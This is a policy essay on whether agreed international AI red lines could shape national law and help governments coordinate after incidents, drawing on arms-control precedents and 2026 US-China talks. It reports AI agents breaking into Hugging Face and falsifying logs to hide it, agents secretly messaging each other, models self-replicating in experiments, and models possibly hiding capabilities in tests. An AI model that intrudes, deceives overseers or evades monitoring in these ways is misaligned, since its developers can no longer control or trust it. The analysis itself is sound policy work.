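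Copying a treaty's wording too closely causes the opposite problem. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention repeats the treaty's very broad definition of a toxic chemical. Federal prosecutors used the law against Carol Anne Bond, who had smeared chemicals on the door and mailbox of her husband's lover and given her a minor burn on the thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because it doubted that Congress had meant to turn a local assault into a chemical weapons case. If a legislature copied the red line against systems that "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons, its courts would likewise have to work out which cases the law was meant to cover.

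Elsewhere, many states legislated only after the UN Security Council told them to. In April 2004 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which made it binding on every state. The resolution requires all states to adopt and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, particularly terrorists (WorldECR, *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’*, 2022). *Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention* (De Vries, 2023) reviewed states' criminal laws on biological weapons and found a clear increase in the 18 years after the resolution. The timing fits the view that the resolution caused much of the increase. But legislatures were also passing other counterterrorism laws after the attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, and some would probably have covered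 biological weapons anyway.

The convention's members are easier to count than their laws. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* puts the number of states parties at 190, after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. Members have asked one another to declare their legislation since 1991, but the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* reports that the vast majority consistently fail to do so. A simple count of members with laws would not mean much, because it would include a state with one criminal clause and no control over its laboratories. VERTIC, a London organization that helps states draft such laws, checks a country's legislation against 137 distinct measures. A United Nations paper reports that the 1540 Committee, which monitors the resolution, had contact points in 156 of the UN's 193 member states by late 2025, but having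 a contact point is little evidence of what a state's police can do.

Resolution 1540's binding force would be hard to reproduce for AI. The General Assembly resolution that the red lines campaign hoped for would not bind anyone. A Chapter VII resolution would, but the United States and China could each veto it. Resolution 1540 also doesn't cover what rival states worry about most, each other's weapons programs, because its duties concern non-state actors.

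### Human control of nuclear launch

An American defense act came five weeks after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons, but the earlier steps make it unlikely that their agreement was the template for the act.

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear use. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review repeated the commitment that October, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House introduced a bill to deny federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The sponsors presented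 the bill as a way to put existing Pentagon policy into law, but it did not pass on its own.

Meanwhile, American diplomats tried to persuade other countries to adopt the policy. They included it in the first version of a political declaration on military AI in February 2023, then dropped it from the version that other countries endorsed in November. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French promise. Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

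On 23 December Biden signed the defense authorization act for 2025. It contains a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires positive human action. Congressional committees had been working on the act since the spring, and its reference to executing a president's decisions is much closer to the Posture Review than to the short sentence from Lima. Most likely, both the Lima sentence and the act come from American policy, and neither caused the other.

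So the national rule was the model for the international one. The international commitment is still useful, because China had not previously made it jointly with the United States. But this sequence does not support the claim that an international text gets legislatures to act. Congress also added little that a court could enforce. A statement of policy creates no offense, and a president who wanted to delegate a launch decision would command the people who would have to object.

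Trump and Xi's unwritten understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions, which goes further than the nuclear promise, may soon provide a better test. If Congress or the Chinese authorities now turned it into a rule that defined "involved", the understanding would be a plausible cause.

### What twenty jurisdictions have prohibited

The best evidence on what legislatures have done about AI so far comes from countries that don't build the most advanced models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Australia, Brazil, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. The researchers searched statutes, official guidance, national strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026 for rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform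 many different tasks. An AI model helped find and classify many of the passages, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction. The researchers found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents, and 127 of those provisions are prohibitions.

Only 22% of the 382 provisions are in binding law, but among prohibitions the share is roughly 40 to 50%. The researchers counted 90 prohibitions on uses of AI, 24 on capabilities, and 13 on harmful outcomes. About half of the use prohibitions are binding, but only a fifth of the capability prohibitions are. The exact share for all prohibitions depends on how many of the outcome prohibitions are binding.

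Enforcement is much thinner, and 56% of the 127 prohibitions don't specify who would notice a breach. Most of the rest leave the company to monitor itself or don't name a monitor, and only 14% of them, about eight prohibitions, name someone independent. The strictest bans omit detection most often, with 27 of the 39 absolute prohibitions naming no means of detecting a breach. Many of these are in criminal codes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or bad publicity to reveal violations.

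Schwab and colleagues conclude that current national practice offers little material for an international agreement on red lines. The international debate centers on what models can do, but these countries mostly prohibit what people do with them, so their regulators usually cannot act until misuse occurs. The researchers found one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capabilities. None of the 127 prohibitions takes effect at a set capability threshold. Even where several jurisdictions address the same danger, they do so in different ways. For loss of control over an AI system, the United Arab Emirates has an ethical principle against AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people, the Australian state of New South Wales asks about kill switches and limits on self-replication, and India's guidelines require human approval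 for critical autonomous actions.

Finding only one weapons prohibition is less alarming than it looks, because the researchers counted only rules aimed at general-purpose AI. A person who uses a chatbot to make a biological weapon breaks the ordinary law of any country that has implemented the convention. But the 1989 act probably doesn't reach an American company whose model helps a stranger with a pathogen, because the company has not *knowingly* assisted him. An AI-specific red line would add most by covering developers in that position.

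The sample also leaves out the United States and China, where companies build the most capable models, and all rules on defense and national security. The researchers based their categories partly on EU law, which favors the EU in any comparison. They recorded what documents require, not what officials do. A Japanese expert told them that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so some rules that look voluntary may work fairly well.

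The evidence that a red line gives national lawmakers a template is mixed. Jurisdictions have borrowed terms from a few international and European texts, so categories do spread. But most of the binding prohibitions are in areas such as child protection, manipulation and civil rights, where national law already banned the underlying conduct and had someone to enforce the ban. Capability bans have no such precedent. Lawmakers could therefore need a template most for these bans, or they could be unwilling to legislate without a familiar legal problem to attach the new rule to.

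### Turning the deception line into a statute

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act shows how much a legislature has to add to a principle before a court can apply it. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in harmful ways. The IDAIS red line on deception instead forbids a system's ability to mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other red lines.

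| | EU AI Act, Article 5 | Red line on deception | What a drafter must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anyone who markets the system, puts it into service or uses it | "No AI system" | The developer, and perhaps whoever runs the model |
| Mental state | A harmful objective or merely a harmful effect | None stated | Liability for failing to test, and a heavier penalty for knowing concealment |
| Threshold | Materially distorted behavior and significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | "Consistently" causing misunderstanding | A maximum rate of misleading results under stated conditions |
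| Evidence | The technique and its effect on people | None stated | A test protocol, an independent tester and access to records |
| Penalty | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None stated | Fines, withdrawal of the model, prosecution for concealment |

Even with all this detail, the European Commission had to publish well over a hundred pages of guidelines on the prohibited practices. Article 5 would also mostly not cover the conduct that worries the scientists, such as a model deceiving its developers in the laboratory, because the act doesn't apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market. Other parts of the act come closer to covering that conduct. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must carry out adversarial testing, and signatories to a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act commit not to proceed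 when the risk of losing control is unacceptable.

The hardest choice for a drafter is which mental state the offense should require. A statute modeled on the 1989 weapons act would punish developers who *knowingly* released a deceptive model, so a developer whose model had deceived it would have a complete defense. Making developers liable regardless of what they knew would remove that defense, but could punish a company that had run every test anyone could think of. A duty of care is more workable. A developer would commit an offense if it released a model without running the tests a competent developer would have run, or if it hid the results.

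By the 3/*n* rule, a tester would need about 300 trials with no misleading results to confirm that the rate is below a 1% limit, and about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%. But the tester also has to recognize a misleading result, which requires knowing what the model can do. One approach is to compare the model's performance on a dangerous task before and after extra training designed to bring out the ability. A large gap would suggest that the first test had understated the danger, but it would not show whether the model had held back or merely needed the practice. The statute would have to specify which of these counts. Regulators would also have to revise the protocol often, so the legislature would do better to leave it to an agency than to write it into the act.

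California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, already addresses some of this behavior. If a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, the act treats this as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report to the state. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The act separately forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. For deception by models, the drafters found conditions precise enough for a statute, but used them to require a report rather than to prohibit the behavior.

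The compliance condition for governments applies to companies too. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could earn an extra €500 million by skipping tests and releasing a model three months early. A fine of 7% would cost it €1.4 billion. If the fine were the only penalty, complying would be more profitable only if the chance of getting caught were above about 36%. A regulator with access to internal records might catch violations that often, but one that waited for complaints probably would not. The power to take a model off the market would deter more, since the company would lose the sales it had hurried to make. The EU's AI Office has this power over general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues found that none of the other AI evaluation bodies in their sample can act on the results of an evaluation.

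### Unenforced laws, military exemptions and laws that came first

The biological convention gives reason to doubt that governments would enforce the laws they copied. CBW Events lists mundane causes of failure, such as legislatures with no time for the bill and agencies with no money to apply it. Some governments have also been unaware that companies on their territory were supplying illicit weapons networks. A more serious problem for the template argument, which Guthrie notes, is that states have less incentive to maintain rigorous implementation at home without routine visits from international inspectors. If so, domestic enforcement cannot fully replace verification, because it partly depends on it. The available help is mostly advice. VERTIC offers its survey template, and UNODA's *1540er* (2026) reports that the UN runs training and published its first voluntary technical guide to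 Resolution 1540. The United Nations reports that delegates at an August 2025 Security Council meeting called for an end to a political deadlock that had left expert posts on the 1540 Committee vacant.

Some agreements never become national law because states sign them but don't ratify them. Of the 95 states that have signed the treaty banning nuclear weapons, 21 have not ratified it. *Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, examined 128 arms control agreements to find out why this happens. It found no statistically significant relationship between failure to ratify and the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of a dispute procedure, or the number of parties. The researchers think domestic politics matters more, but they base this on individual cases and earlier literature, not on their data. The study came out of a two-day research sprint and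 should carry limited weight, but it suggests that removing verification from a red line would not by itself make legislatures adopt it any faster.

Military exemptions are a more serious problem, because they are already standard. The EU's AI Act excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. South Korea's framework act on AI exempts systems developed and used solely for defense or security, and leaves the details to a presidential decree. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, so far the only binding international treaty on AI, has a similar exemption. Article IV of the biological convention has no such exemption, and an AI agreement could follow it. But governments would resist, and even if the law formally covered a military laboratory, a civilian agency might never inspect it. The template argument is therefore much stronger for commercial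 models than for the state programs that make governments distrust one another.

Much of the law also came before the international text that might have inspired it. The European Commission proposed a ban on manipulative AI in April 2021, almost three years before the scientists met in Beijing. California's legislature took up SB 53 in January 2025, and the governor signed it in the same month that the Global Call began. The wider scientific debate may have had some influence, but neither legislature needed an agreed list of red lines. Schwab and colleagues themselves argue that countries can close many of the gaps in their domestic law, such as evaluation bodies without powers, before governments agree on which capabilities to prohibit.

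An agreed text could still set a common standard across countries, which separate national laws cannot do. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must meet two further conditions to fall under its rules. A developer can therefore face strict duties for a model in one market and none in the other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that a company, unlike an army, can move to a country with laxer rules, and that Meta has withheld a model from the EU. They are unsure how often strict rules drive companies away. If lawmakers fear losing companies this way, a common standard should make it easier to legislate, because a company would gain less by moving.

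That benefit depends on which countries adopt the standard. None of the twenty jurisdictions hosts a frontier developer, so none can control a model while its developer is still training it. They can set conditions for selling it, and a large market such as the EU can make those conditions expensive to ignore. But subpoenas, whistleblower protection and criminal charges work best where the engineers and their records are, which for the most capable models means the United States and China. If thirty other countries wrote a red line into law, those powers would still go unused unless the United States and China adopted it too.

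## The argument that an agreed line helps governments act together after an incident

The arguments from norms and national law are about preventing violations, but supporters of red lines also argue that an agreed line would help governments act together when prevention fails. Suppose an AI system causes serious harm, or nearly does, and the event becomes public. Several governments might want to suspend a type of model or demand a developer's records, but none wants to act alone. If they had agreed beforehand which events call for a response, each would have a reason to expect the others to act. Inspectors would be less necessary for this purpose than for prevention, because the incident would provide much of the evidence.

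### How people settle on the same answer

The economist Thomas Schelling developed the underlying idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go if they had to meet someone in New York City and could not communicate beforehand. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When he asked 42 people to name heads or tails and try to match a partner, 36 chose heads. A random pair of them would have matched about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if each had tossed a coin. Heads is a focal point because people expect others to choose it, even though it is no better an answer than tails.

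Schelling used the same reasoning to explain why the main armies in Europe did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. They could have settled on many other limits, such as using gas only against soldiers, only in defense or only after a warning. But each side had to guess what the other would accept, and "no gas" was the simplest rule to guess. A rule that allowed some gas would have left open how much, where and when. By this standard, the AI red line against systems that "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons is a poor focal point, because it leaves similar questions open.

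The political scientist Barry Weingast applied the idea to resistance against rulers in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). Groups of citizens could stop an abusive ruler by resisting together, but a group that resists alone fails and suffers for it. The groups also disagree about what counts as abuse, and a ruler can exploit this by sharing the proceeds with some of them. Weingast argues that a constitution or pact helps by listing limits in advance, so that each group knows which acts the others will resist. One of his examples is the English settlement of 1688–89. The Tories had tolerated royal attacks on the Whigs until James II attacked the Tories too, and the two parties then agreed on a list of things that no king could do. Like governments today, they had no higher authority to enforce what they agreed.

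In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000), the legal scholar Richard McAdams argued that ordinary law also works partly by coordinating people's expectations. If a traffic light fails and a bystander starts directing cars, drivers tend to follow his signals even though he can't fine them. A driver he tells to stop expects the cross traffic to move, so stopping is in her interest.

McAdams and Janice Nadler tested this in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (2005) with the game Hawk/Dove, in which two players each choose whether to insist or give way. For example, a player who insists while the other gives way might get 2, and the other 0. If both give way they get 1 each, and if both insist they lose 1 each. Each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, but both would rather be the one who insists. With these example payoffs, if neither can tell which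 role to take, in equilibrium each insists half the time, so both insist in a quarter of games.

The experimenters compared players who received no message with players who received one pointing to an outcome in which one player insisted and the other gave way. In one version, a visibly random mechanical device selected the message. In two others, a fellow participant delivered it, chosen at random in one and on merit in the other. All three kinds of message made that outcome more common, though none was binding. A human speaker had significantly more influence than the mechanical device only when chosen on merit.

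The experiment supports the claim that recommendations without penalties can change behavior even when people's interests partly conflict. It also suggests that the source of a recommendation matters, so governments might take more notice of a list of red lines from respected scientists than of one from an unknown body. But players in the laboratory could see the payoffs and knew exactly what the message recommended, while governments would have to interpret an AI incident before they could coordinate a response.

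### When responding is worth the cost

An invented example makes the argument more exact. Two governments each gain 5 if both respond to an incident, and responding costs each of them 2. A government that responds alone pays the 2 and gains nothing. If *q* is the chance that the other government responds, the expected value of responding is

5q − 2,

which is positive only if *q* is above 0.4. Each would come out ahead by 3 if both acted, but neither acts if each doubts the other too much.

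Now suppose a government might act at any of four points: when an AI agent breaks into a foreign computer system, when losses pass a certain sum, when someone dies, or when operators fail to shut a system down. If all four seem equally plausible and the response works only when both governments choose the same one, each has a 0.25 chance of matching the other's choice. Responding is then worth −0.75 on average, so both wait.

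Naming one trigger in advance can change this. Let *s* be the chance that the other government will act on the named trigger, and suppose that it otherwise still picks among the four at random. The chance of a match on the named trigger is

s + (1 − s)/4,

which is above 0.4 whenever *s* is above 0.2. So a government can be fairly cynical about an agreement and still find it worthwhile to respond. The other government has to hold a similar belief, which is why the two need to name the trigger publicly. A trigger in a confidential memo to one of them would do nothing.

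The agreement doesn't guarantee a response. If each government is convinced that the other will do nothing, doing nothing remains the best choice for both. Vague wording can also cancel most of the benefit of naming a trigger, because the two may disagree about whether the incident crossed the line. With *s* at 0.6, the chance of a match is 0.7, but if there is only an even chance that the other government agrees the line was crossed, the overall chance falls to 0.35 and both wait again.

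The example also assumes that both governments want a joint response. A government that would gain only 1 from a joint response stays out even if it is certain that the other will act, and naming a trigger doesn't change that. In a later experiment, reported in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (2008), Nadler and McAdams similarly found that, with penalties held constant, a mandatory rule in a property dispute influenced people only when the dispute had an element of coordination. A red line is likewise of little use against a government that prefers the incident to the remedy, for instance because the remedy would shut down its leading company.

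### Whether the proposed lines are clear enough

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, criticized the Global Call on this point in 2025. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety and helped organize the call, answered him in the same discussion. Habryka defined a red line as an identifiable threshold that sets off drastic regulatory action when crossed, and he found almost none among the campaign's examples. He wrote that the line on weapons of mass destruction had arguably been crossed already, that governments were already using AI for mass surveillance, and that models kept improving on self-replication tests without any natural stopping point. He made up three absurd red lines, including one against AI systems that take water from communities with shortages, and said he could not tell them apart in form from the real ones. He expected conflict later,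 when signatories discovered that they had meant different things.

Segerie conceded that lines on AI behavior have a problematic gray area, but he argued that governments should create a threshold if no natural one exists. He gave the example of aircraft and nuclear plant regulators, who work with a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, such as 1 in 10,000 per year. They could have chosen a limit ten times higher or lower, he argued, as long as everyone used the same one. He would leave the detailed definitions to a technical body, which could update them as the science changed.

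Segerie is right that an arbitrary threshold can work. A slightly higher or lower blood alcohol limit for drivers would still give the police a usable rule. But the police can measure alcohol, whereas nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe. Engineers estimate it before a reactor opens, using methods their regulator accepts, and a later meltdown would not by itself show that the risk was above 1 in 10,000. Segerie's analogy therefore suits licensing within one country better than a joint response to an incident, which requires a trigger that all the governments can see.

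He also offered more precise candidates from OpenAI's safety framework. One would be crossed if a model sped up research so much that the company achieved a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months. This is much more specific than the IDAIS line on self-improvement. But only the company has the records needed to measure it, so a foreign government would learn that the line had been crossed only if the company announced it or somebody leaked it.

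Another of Segerie's answers supports Habryka's case. Segerie said that the call would probably have failed if it had included specific red lines, and that even the core team was unsure about the wording, because he thought some versions would do net harm. Vague wording was a sensible way to collect signatures, but the people with the strongest motive to find an obvious line had not yet found one. This suggests that governments will not converge on one by themselves.

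### A claim that models had already crossed

A case from December 2024 shows what can happen without a clear threshold. Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave two models, one from Meta and one from the Chinese company Alibaba, software for running commands on a computer and told them to copy themselves. A trial succeeded if a separate copy was running at the end. Meta's model succeeded in five of its ten trials and Alibaba's in nine of ten. The researchers called for international collaboration on governing self-replication.

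Whether the models crossed the line depends on how one reads it. The IDAIS text forbids a system to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The Fudan team had asked for the copies and supplied the tools, so a skeptic could say that the models had both. The team could answer that nobody helped the models with the individual steps, and that a model able to copy itself on request could also do it unasked. Copying files within one computer is also much easier than escaping a company's control and paying for new servers. In April 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, which splits self-replication into 20 families of tasks, including obtaining computing power and passing identity checks. The institute found that the five models it tested could do many of the tasks but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own.

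Two competent teams thus reached opposite conclusions on much the same question within five months, partly because they had defined it differently, and nobody had the authority to choose between them. The Fudan claim concerned models from one American and one Chinese company, so neither government could have dismissed it as an attack only on its own side. Yet it led to no joint response, and people could still download both models. A tribunal might have ruled that the Fudan experiment was not a crossing, but even that ruling would have helped by clarifying what would count as one.

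### Gene-edited babies and the sarin attack at Ghouta

Incidents involving other technologies show that a clear line can help. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Three years earlier, the organizers of an international summit on gene editing had declared that it would be irresponsible to proceed with such births until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed. Chinese rules from 2003 already prohibited the procedure but carried no criminal penalty.

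People could easily tell that the line had been crossed, because the birth of a baby from an edited embryo is a clear event and He Jiankui had announced the births himself. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned him almost immediately, as did the organizers of a second summit that opened in Hong Kong that week. In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally. A year later, China's legislature made it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years. When a Russian biologist proposed in 2019 to edit embryos, Russia's health ministry called clinical use premature.

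The agreed line probably made it easier for scientists to condemn He Jiankui quickly and almost unanimously. But the case is weaker evidence that a line helps *governments* coordinate, because China could punish a scientist on its own territory without anyone's help and had little to lose by doing so. There is still no treaty against gene-edited babies.

The sarin attack on Ghouta, an area outside Damascus, on 21 August 2013 is a harder test of this argument. A year earlier, President Obama had said that the United States would treat the movement or use of "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" as a red line. This left it unclear whether a smaller attack would cross the line. In June 2013 the American government concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin on a small scale, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people, and it responded only with more support for the opposition. The Ghouta attack was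 clearly large enough to cross the line, killing more than 1,400 people by the American estimate.

The governments that wanted to punish Syria still failed to act together. The British parliament voted against military action, and Obama asked Congress for an authorization he seemed unlikely to get. Russia, Syria's ally, blamed the rebels. UN inspectors confirmed that someone had used sarin, but they had no mandate to determine who. But on 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors then oversaw the removal and destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

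The convention made this agreement much easier by supplying a ready definition of the forbidden weapons, an organization to inspect them, and a remedy that Russia could accept without admitting that its ally was guilty. The American threat of force probably did more than the convention to get Syria to negotiate, so the line alone does not explain the result. But the case suggests that governments can sometimes agree on what to do after an incident without agreeing on who was to blame.

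Syria broke its promise. International investigators concluded that its forces had used chlorine in 2014 and 2015, and sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate that November. The United States attacked a Syrian air base on its own in 2017, and Britain and France joined it in further strikes a year later. In Weingast's terms, once Syria had kept one powerful member of the group on its side, a clear line was not enough to unite the rest.

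### The incidents of 2026

Governments had several AI incidents to respond to in 2026. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. They tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Australia later announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data from Medicare, the country's public insurance scheme.

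The attack on Hugging Face comes close to crossing at least two of the five IDAIS red lines. The agents carried out a cyberattack on their own, but the line on cyberattacks covers only systems able to cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". They also falsified logs, but the line on deception covers only systems that "consistently" mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross one of the other lines. A government could have made a decent case that a line had been crossed, and the US government could have disputed it clause by clause. No such argument seems to have taken place. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI incidents at length since then, but they do not appear to have invoked the IDAIS list or any other existing red line.

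Another incident may have done more to bring the two governments together. On 18 September, CNN reported that an American intelligence analyst had used a chatbot in the spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. American forces had already begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped them. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary that retells the story, notes that the two governments began talks on an AI channel only two days after CNN published it. Neither government has publicly connected the talks to the incident, and the Pentagon declined to comment, so the link is only a guess. If CNN's account is correct, an AI error that crossed none of the five IDAIS lines nearly caused a military clash.

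### A channel without a list of triggers

At those talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports. After the September summit, the two governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The official wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* does not define "incident". The governments also did not settle on a common name for the technology. Berkowitz reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement calls it AI.

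Berkowitz also noted that nobody outside the talks could tell which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. Huxiu's commentary describes this as an unresolved dispute about who decides that a threat to national security is serious. According to the commentary, China insists on reciprocity because it does not want the United States to set the threshold alone. If this is right, the two governments still need to agree on who sets it.

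Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that news should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Bessent's test was a possible threat to national security. Applying these four tests to the incidents of 2026 gives different results:

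| Possible trigger | Hugging Face | Australian health portal | Chinese cargo ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent enters a system in the US or China without permission (Triolo) | Yes | No, a third country | No |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Not clearly | Not clearly | No, but narrowly avoided |
| Nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure (Sisson) | No | Doubtful | No |
| A possible threat to national security (Bessent) | Arguable | Arguable for Australia | Yes |

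The four tests resemble the four triggers in the invented example. An American official who used Triolo's test would report the attack on Hugging Face, but a Chinese counterpart who used Chan's would not see why it had been reported. In the cargo ship case, only Bessent's test calls for a notification.

Triolo's test is probably the closest to Schelling's "no gas". It depends on whether an agent entered a system without permission, which the victim can often discover, and nobody has to measure harm. But both governments also break into foreign computers on purpose. A government that did so might claim that an agent had acted by itself, or deny that an agent was involved. The test would work best for incidents that a company reports against its own interest.

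Governments also need to learn of an incident before they can report it. Triolo said that both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, neither gets the information it needs. No US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and bills to require this have stalled in Congress. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September commits them to find and fix safety problems, but it doesn't require them to tell a regulator, and it sets no reporting deadlines. The main federal office for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million.

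According to the commentary, China has more power over its companies but has divided the work among several ministries and agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or internal logs. These gaps weaken the claim that an incident supplies its own evidence. Hugging Face was a victim that could report the incident itself. If a dangerous model had misbehaved inside a developer's laboratory, the government responsible for notifying the other might not have known.

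Even without a red line, a channel lets one government tell the other that a strange intrusion was an accident before the other plans a retaliation. It could also help them coordinate, because a notification makes clear that both governments know of the event and that each knows the other knows. But it gives them no agreed response. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

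### What the November meeting produced

On 10 November, Bessent said that in the next round the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of them (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The channel was not yet working in mid-November. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that communication had so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. That may be enough while those officials are in office and on good terms, but this is hard to guarantee in the crises the channel is meant for.

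Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Chinese state media reported that Xi had called for better coordination on AI safety risks and for always keeping AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). According to the Chinese account, there would also be more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought at least some minimal limits would be good. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, Trump said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. On the same day, he told other Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation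 of AI'* (2026)).

The understanding on military AI has the same defect. Bessent gave at least two versions of it in the interview where he announced it. One was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and another was that no "major military operation" should start without a human, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might not. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. After an incident with an autonomous drone, the two governments could sincerely disagree about whether either had broken the understanding.

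Trump went a little further at a press conference on 20 November, announcing that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. The November talks therefore produced a shared willingness to have limits, but no public list of triggers. The willingness matters because a focal point cannot help governments that don't want to coordinate. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart could draw up such a list without solving the verification problem. They could start with the attack on Hugging Face and the near-boarding of the cargo ship, and decide for each whether one government should have called the other.

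## The argument that uncheckable bans mislead their signatories and invite accusations

Some critics of an uncheckable ban are as worried about AI as the people campaigning for one. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, published the first US government-commissioned assessment of catastrophic AI risk. In October 2026 they told the podcast host Liron Shapira that they expected a deadly rogue AI incident, and gave the example of a month-long power failure that hits 93 million people and kills two million. They expect Trump to deal directly with Xi afterwards. Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. Trump would have to make sure that China stopped, and Harris said the technology to confirm this with confidence does not exist today.

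The brothers were discussing a slowdown, which other governments could partly check by counting chips and data centers. If today's technology can't verify even that, it is less able still to verify a ban on deceptive models. The brothers don't oppose a deal, but they want the United States to prepare the means of enforcing one before the accident happens.

Writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) before the September summit, James Lewis called demands for an international agreement on AI "premature" and considered two forms it might take. One was a general political pledge not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons. It would need the support of the Chinese, Russian and American presidents, who he thought were occupied with other things. The other was a set of performance thresholds, like those of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restricts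 missile exports partly by range and payload. An engineer can work out whether a missile could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers, but Lewis argues that nobody understands AI well enough to set thresholds that would last.

Trump and Xi have since discussed AI at two summits, so getting the presidents' attention is less of an obstacle than Lewis expected. His doubt about thresholds still looks right, because neither government has published one. For now, governments that want a red line have few options besides a general pledge. Critics think such a pledge could do harm as well as fail.

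### How much a signature reveals

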